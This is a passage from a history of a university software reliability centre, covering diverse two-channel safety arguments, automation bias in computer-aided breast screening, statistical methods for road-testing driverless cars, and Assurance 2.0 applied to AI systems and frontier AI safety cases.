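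Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, started with a single leg, a test like the one in the table above, which gives 99% confidence in the claim only if the test is realistic. Suppose that the assessor is only 99% sure that it is. In the worst case, the claim is false whenever the assumption is, and the total doubt is

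$$0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \approx 0.02$$

so a small worry about the test has doubled the doubt. More testing can shrink the first term but leaves the second untouched. A different kind of evidence might reduce it, such as a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

If the two arguments, or legs, were independent and each gave 90% confidence, together they would give 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood thought such independence unlikely in practice. Engineers may use the same specification for the proof and for deciding which test answers are correct. If the specification is wrong, the program can pass both and still do the wrong thing. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cited a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light. Over more than a century, the physicists remained overconfident about their accuracy even though many independent groups checked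 each other's work.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analysed a safety argument with a testing leg and a proof leg. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts bear on which others, and included the chances that the specification was wrong and that the program checking the test answers was wrong. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third of what remained after testing alone. This is a real gain, but much less than would be expected if the two legs were independent and the proof were strong.

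Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a second leg lowered confidence in a system even though its evidence was entirely favourable. For example, a surprisingly clean test may be a sign that the checking program is missing failures. They took no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems, but the result is still a good reason to ask what two legs have in common before treating them as separate evidence.

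### A channel that might be perfect

Littlewood's work on diversity had shown why an assessor cannot simply multiply two programs' probabilities of failure on demand. Sizewell B suggested a way round this. Its primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could credibly claim it had no faults. The secondary system was much simpler, so it might have had no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed the idea. John Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California. They considered a complex channel A, with a pfd of $p_A$, and a simple channel B, which has a probability $p_B$ of being imperfect. "Perfect" here means that B will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Either channel can shut the reactor down, so the system can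 fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assumed the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does, and obtained

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The assessor cannot multiply two pfds in this way because some demands are harder than others, but whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand. B either has a fault somewhere or it does not, and a failure of A on a hard demand does not change that. So if $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, the two events are independent and the assessor can multiply their probabilities.

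In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails during testing, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and so trust B less as well. Littlewood and Rushby dealt with this by setting aside a probability $C$ that some common mistake defeats both channels. The chance of failure is then at most

$$C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

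They suggested 1 in 100,000 for $C$, 1 in 1,000 for $p_A$ and 1 in 100 for $p_B$, which gives a bound of about 2 in 100,000. Improving the channels further has little effect. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000 because $C$ alone is 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, also at the centre, found an alternative that doesn't need $C$. The assessor multiplies the bounds claimed for $p_A$ and $p_B$ and adds the doubts about them. For example, an assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for $p_B$, can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below one in a hundred million. But the remaining 15% is a lot of doubt for a reactor, and under the pessimistic rule of 2007 it would far outweigh the small pfd.

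Justifying a value for $p_B$ is harder. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. A proof helps, but the specification may still be wrong. With their result, the assessor does not have to estimate how often two programs fail together, but must make a new judgement about one of them. This seems a good exchange only when B is very simple. A second channel can also shut the reactor down unnecessarily, so its designers have to weigh the protection it adds against these false alarms.

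The centre also extended its work on diversity to security. Ilir Gashi, who later became director, and colleagues studied whether combining antivirus products protects better than using one alone. The same reasoning applies to running different operating systems, since an attack that works on one may fail on another.

### When the second channel is a person

Many systems rely on a person to catch a computer's mistakes, or the reverse. In breast screening, a specialist reads an X-ray image (a mammogram) and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. A computer aid can mark suspicious areas so that the specialist does not overlook them, but it can also leave a cancer unmarked or mark healthy tissue.

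Strigini and Povyakalo studied such aids with Eugenio Alberdi and Peter Ayton, first within DIRC, the collaboration on dependability, and later in a project for Cancer Research UK. They wrote a 2005 conference paper on unreliable computer advice in breast screening and one in 2009 on why people's decisions are sometimes worse with computer support. Earlier research on human factors had found that decision aids can lead people into mistakes they would not have made alone. According to the Centre for Software Reliability, the screening study discovered previously unreported patterns of behaviour and helped to explain automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's advice too much weight.

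The reader and the aid resemble a two-channel system, except that the reader can see what the aid has marked. Suppose that readers working alone miss 20% of cancers and the aid leaves 10% unmarked. If their failures were independent, 2% of cancers would escape both. If readers miss half of the cancers that the aid leaves unmarked, 5% escape both. The unmarked cancers may be harder to see, as the centre's models of diverse software would suggest, or the absence of a mark may have reassured the readers. To tell which, researchers have to compare readers' decisions on the same mammograms with and without the aid.

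## Machine learning, AI and a new university name, 2019 to 2026

An assessor can normally test a program against its specification, the description of what it should do. But nobody can write a full specification for the part of a driverless car that recognises pedestrians, because there is no exact description of how a pedestrian looks to a camera. Engineers instead train a neural network on labelled examples. They can measure how often it is right on other examples, but they cannot prove that its design is correct.

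Test results also go out of date faster. Developers of driverless cars retrain the software while still testing it, and the new version may fail at a junction that the old one handled. Conditions change too, for example when a company moves its cars to a city with more rain.

### How far a driverless car has to travel

Kizito Salako and Strigini of the centre worked on this problem with Xingyu Zhao and others at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adapted conservative Bayesian inference to cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to cars that change during testing.

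They used a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for comparison. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To claim with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. The arithmetic is the same as for testing a reactor's shutdown system. Waymo, the former Google project, had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads when the 2020 paper was written.

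RAND's calculation gives no credit for anything the assessor knew before the driving began. In the method of Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the car already meets an engineering goal $\epsilon$, which is much stricter than the limit $p$ that the assessor wants to claim. The most pessimistic belief consistent with that statement is that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and that a car that misses it is only just worse than $p$, which makes it hard to expose by driving. After $n$ miles without a fatality, the assessor's confidence that the car is within the limit is at least

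$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Setting this equal to the required confidence $c$ gives the distance:

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

If the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, the distances needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as they are come out as follows:

| Confidence, before road testing, that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a fatality |
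|---|---|
| Not used (RAND's method) | 275 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The second row requires fewer miles almost entirely because of the assessor's initial belief. The assessor is already 90% sure of something much stronger than the claim, and 69 million miles of driving add five percentage points. An assessor who started at 95% would need no driving. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal.

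So the 90% needs a good justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. If the subsystem does not use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor could then ask how many similar systems, verified in the same way, had proved free of dangerous faults after long use. This is reasonable, but a young industry has little such history.

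For a stricter limit of about four fatalities per billion miles, the 90% assessor needs about 186 million miles without a fatality, or 3.9 billion miles with one. The distance grows so much because the most pessimistic belief is now that a car that meets its goal would almost never have a fatality, so a fatality is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. To limit this effect, the assessor has to state the lowest fatality rate any car could achieve, since tyres burst however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one fatality in $10^{15}$ miles. Raising it to one in $10^{11}$ reduces the distance required after one fatality to about 1.6 billion miles, but makes no difference if there has been no fatality.

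They also calculated how much more testing is needed when the developer updates the software. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if only 80% sure, about 170 million. The new version can need more miles than the old one did because the assessor's 90% confidence in the goal applied only to the old version. The same calculation covers a move to a new city.

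Zhao and colleagues also applied reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's records of disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the car. As Littlewood's group had advised in the 1980s, they checked each model's forecasts against later events and used its past errors to correct it. They recommended the forecasts for planning tests but not for judging safety. As a car improves, its human driver may pay less attention and fail to take over when necessary, so disengagements can fall without the car becoming safer.

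Salako and Muhammad (2026) continued work on the method in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They considered a monitor that can block a dangerous manoeuvre. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed, not which way. They found that an assessor who uses such a log cautiously can still end up far too optimistic. Logs that record the type of failure can be hard to produce, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to simulate what would have happened had it not braked, and the simulation may be wrong.

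Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal by Bishop and others for releasing vehicles in stages. A company would begin with little exposure to risk and expand as its vehicles accumulated safe miles. This seems more practical than requiring hundreds of millions of test miles before carrying the first passenger, although the first stage still depends on prior belief.

### TIGARS and the Intel institute

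The centre also took part in two collaborations on driverless cars. In October 2019 Bloomfield, Strigini, Peter Popov and their City colleague Artur Garcez joined a research institute that Intel had founded with several European universities. According to the centre, membership brought US$278,000 from Intel for research on justifying the safety of autonomous vehicles.

The other was TIGARS, a project by Adelard, City and three Japanese partners. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) examined which existing techniques still work for learned components. One popular technique proves that small changes to a particular input will not change a network's answer. Bloomfield and colleagues judged that such a proof provides no evidence that the whole vehicle is robust, and warned that some vision software may be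 impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety. They also noted that ordinary bugs in the code that prepares training data can make the network less accurate.

They recommended using monitors and different kinds of components so that safety depends less on any one network. Consistent with the centre's work on design diversity, they also warned against assuming that the components would fail independently.

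### Assurance 2.0, step by step

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) responded to the same difficulties by making assurance cases stricter. They thought existing cases had worked well for traditional systems but were working poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Their main example is a case that uses test results to support a claim about a system's reliability.

The first requirement is that arguments should be *deductive*, meaning that the main claim must be true if the supporting claims are true. For example, engineers might support the claim that their tests were sound with three others: the program that checks the answers is correct, the test procedure is sound, and they tested the actual software. Something else could still have gone wrong, so Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a *side claim* that nothing else could have made the tests unsound, with its own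 evidence. If that evidence is not ready, the engineers leave the side claim visibly unsupported as a reminder.

They then weigh the evidence. It is not enough that evidence $e$ fits a claim $c$, because it might fit equally well if the claim were false. One measure, by the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the two possibilities:

$$\frac{P(e \mid c) - P(e \mid \text{not } c)}{P(e \mid c) + P(e \mid \text{not } c)}$$

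Suppose that the checking program performed well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed. If it was equally likely to perform well there whether or not it is right for the new version, its performance is no evidence that it is right. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually expect engineers to calculate these probabilities. Roughly judging them as low, medium or high is enough to prompt engineers to ask whether the evidence supports the claim.

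The engineers also search for *defeaters*, specific doubts that would undermine a claim or argument if upheld. Suppose an analyst claims that the system passed a thousand tests. A reviewer objects that a poor system could also do this eventually if nobody counted the failures in between. The analyst changes the claim to a thousand successive tests without a failure, with no other failures seen. The case includes both the objection and the answer. A second team can also write a *countercase* to argue that the main claim is false, and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

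Some doubts always remain, so Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case if the engineers have examined every doubt they know of, made a conscious decision about those that remain, and found none that would credibly change the conclusion. The engineers can then estimate their confidence in the whole case by multiplying their confidence in the separate claims, if these are independent, or more cautiously by adding up the doubts. Other researchers had shown that 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence could all give implausible answers. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their problem is simpler, because in a fully deductive case the only doubts to combine are those about the evidence.

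The method helps engineers see gaps in a case but not fill them. For a learned component, the hardest claim to support may be the side claim that the engineers have found every threat. Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers and managers, but left evaluating the method in industry for later.

### Assuring the system around the model

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the premise that testing alone cannot give very high confidence. Engineers therefore need to understand thoroughly how the critical components work, which is not feasible for machine learning. Zhao explains in *此安全非彼安全* (2026), an essay on translating "safety" and "security" into Chinese, that Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is to reduce the need to trust the learned parts. They would surround these with monitors, diverse components and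 simpler guards that engineers can justify by conventional means.

A hospital might use a neural network to recommend doses for an infusion pump. A short conventional program could act as a guard, refusing any dose above the patient's safe limit. The hospital would still rely on the network for a good dose, but not to prevent an overdose. The guard has the same role as the simple channel in the two-channel systems that Littlewood and Rushby analysed in 2012. Engineers can reasonably hope to make the guard free of faults.

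This works well when the dangerous action has a simple definition. It is harder for a driverless car, because a guard has to detect what is on the road and may need machine learning to do so. It is harder still for a chatbot, since no short program can recognise every dangerous piece of advice.

Two short papers presented the argument to people working on AI safety. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote one of them, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), for a conference that the British government's AI Safety Institute held in Berkeley. The conference was about frontier AI safety frameworks, the policies by which developers of the most capable models manage serious risks. Bloomfield and Rushby drew on the engineering of systems such as aircraft flight control, and one of their main questions was what the system is. They also distinguished safety, which concerns the harm a system may do to its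 surroundings, from security, which concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system.

Security and safety can overlap. Zhao gives the example of an attacker who gets a false software update into a car and changes how its sensors interpret the road. This breaches security and also defeats a claim that the car is safe.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) objected that attention was moving from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when they thought it should move the other way. A model that is harmless when it drafts letters may be dangerous when it controls a pump, so nobody can judge its safety without knowing its use. They seem right, but somebody also has to assess general-purpose models themselves. Their developers cannot foresee every system that will include them, and the people who build those systems need reliable information about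 the models.

### Applying the method to frontier AI

Researchers outside the centre have tried Assurance 2.0 on a frontier model. Barrett, Fox and colleagues, working for a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, did this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They started from a published template for an *inability* argument, in which a model is considered safe because it lacks the skill to do a particular kind of harm. The main claim was that releasing the model would not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The two narrower claims supporting it were that the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack.

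They calculated the confidence in a fragment of the case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% in each part:

$$0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993$$

Adding up the doubts gives nearly the same figure, since a total doubt of 5% leaves about 0.7% for each part. If confidence in each part were only 95%, confidence in the fragment would be about 70%. Barrett and colleagues expected a complete case to be harder, and doubted that anyone could reach 99.3% on questions about future events. For a catastrophic risk, even 95% confidence would be much too low.

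The result depends on the structure of the argument. Barrett and colleagues assumed that its parts were independent and all necessary, and noted that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. The centre's earlier work on two-legged arguments supports this, but also suggests that the gain would be smaller than it looks if the arguments shared a weakness.

Barrett and colleagues also tried asking language models for the probabilities instead of human experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong. They concluded that credible figures are very hard to obtain, but that trying to obtain them improves the case. They also recommended having people from outside the company look for defeaters.

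Safety engineers at the University of York have criticised much of the wider work on AI safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers tend to write the case after building the model, to justify its release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in tests. They also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues used, because it presents evidence for the claim about new kinds of attack without an argument connecting the two.

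Feakins and colleagues do not discuss Assurance 2.0, and their criticism does not count against it. Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to start the case early in the design and to explain how each piece of evidence supports its claim. Feakins and colleagues mention the work by Barrett and colleagues only as something future research could build on. Their criticism does affect the example, though, because calculating confidence carefully cannot make up for a missing argument.

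### Whose work it is

The centre can claim only part of the AI assurance work. According to City St George's, Bloomfield still spends most of his time at Adelard. The main projects had the following origins:

| Work | Main contributors | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Road testing, 2019 | Heriot-Watt and the centre | Partly the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) |
| TIGARS, 2020 | Adelard, with Popov and others at the partner institutions | Partly a programme of Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York, with support from the Department for Transport |
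| *Assurance 2.0*, 2020 | Bloomfield (Adelard and City) and Rushby (SRI) | Adelard and SRI |
| *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, 2024 | Bloomfield (City) and Rushby (SRI) | An SRI project for DARPA, the American defence research agency |

The work on the statistics of road testing came largely from the centre and Heriot-Watt. Assurance 2.0 is better described as joint work by Adelard and SRI, although one author also holds a chair at City. Adelard is now part of NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, and still works on assurance. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), a talk given for Adelard to dependability researchers that May, included AI safety cases.

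### New names and a new director

The university changed its name twice while Strigini was director, but the centre kept its own name. City University London became City, University of London in 2016, when it joined the federal University of London. In 2024 it merged with St George's, University of London, which taught medicine and health sciences in Tooting, and became City St George's, University of London.

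Ilir Gashi succeeded Strigini as director in January 2025. He has spent almost his whole career at the centre. According to City St George's, he joined as a research assistant in July 2003, the year he graduated from the university, and completed a doctorate in software reliability there in 2007. He headed the computer science department from 2019 to 2023 and became a professor in October 2025.

In 2021 a paper on diverse operating systems that Gashi had co-written ten years earlier won a "test of time" award from the main conference on dependable computing. He has since extended his work on diversity to machine learning. Developers usually train many neural networks with different settings and keep the best one. In a 2021 paper, Gashi and two colleagues instead combined the networks from such a search to detect malicious software. He and Salako also worked on a 2025 paper about explaining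 the behaviour of malware detectors whose inner workings are hidden.

Gashi now leads a project, funded jointly by BT and the EPSRC, on generative AI for responding to cyberattacks. It runs from October 2024 to 2029, and one of his doctoral students is writing a thesis on the same subject. The centre's earlier findings on automation bias may be useful in this work, because a security analyst who acts on a model's advice is in much the same position as a specialist who reads a mammogram with a computer aid.
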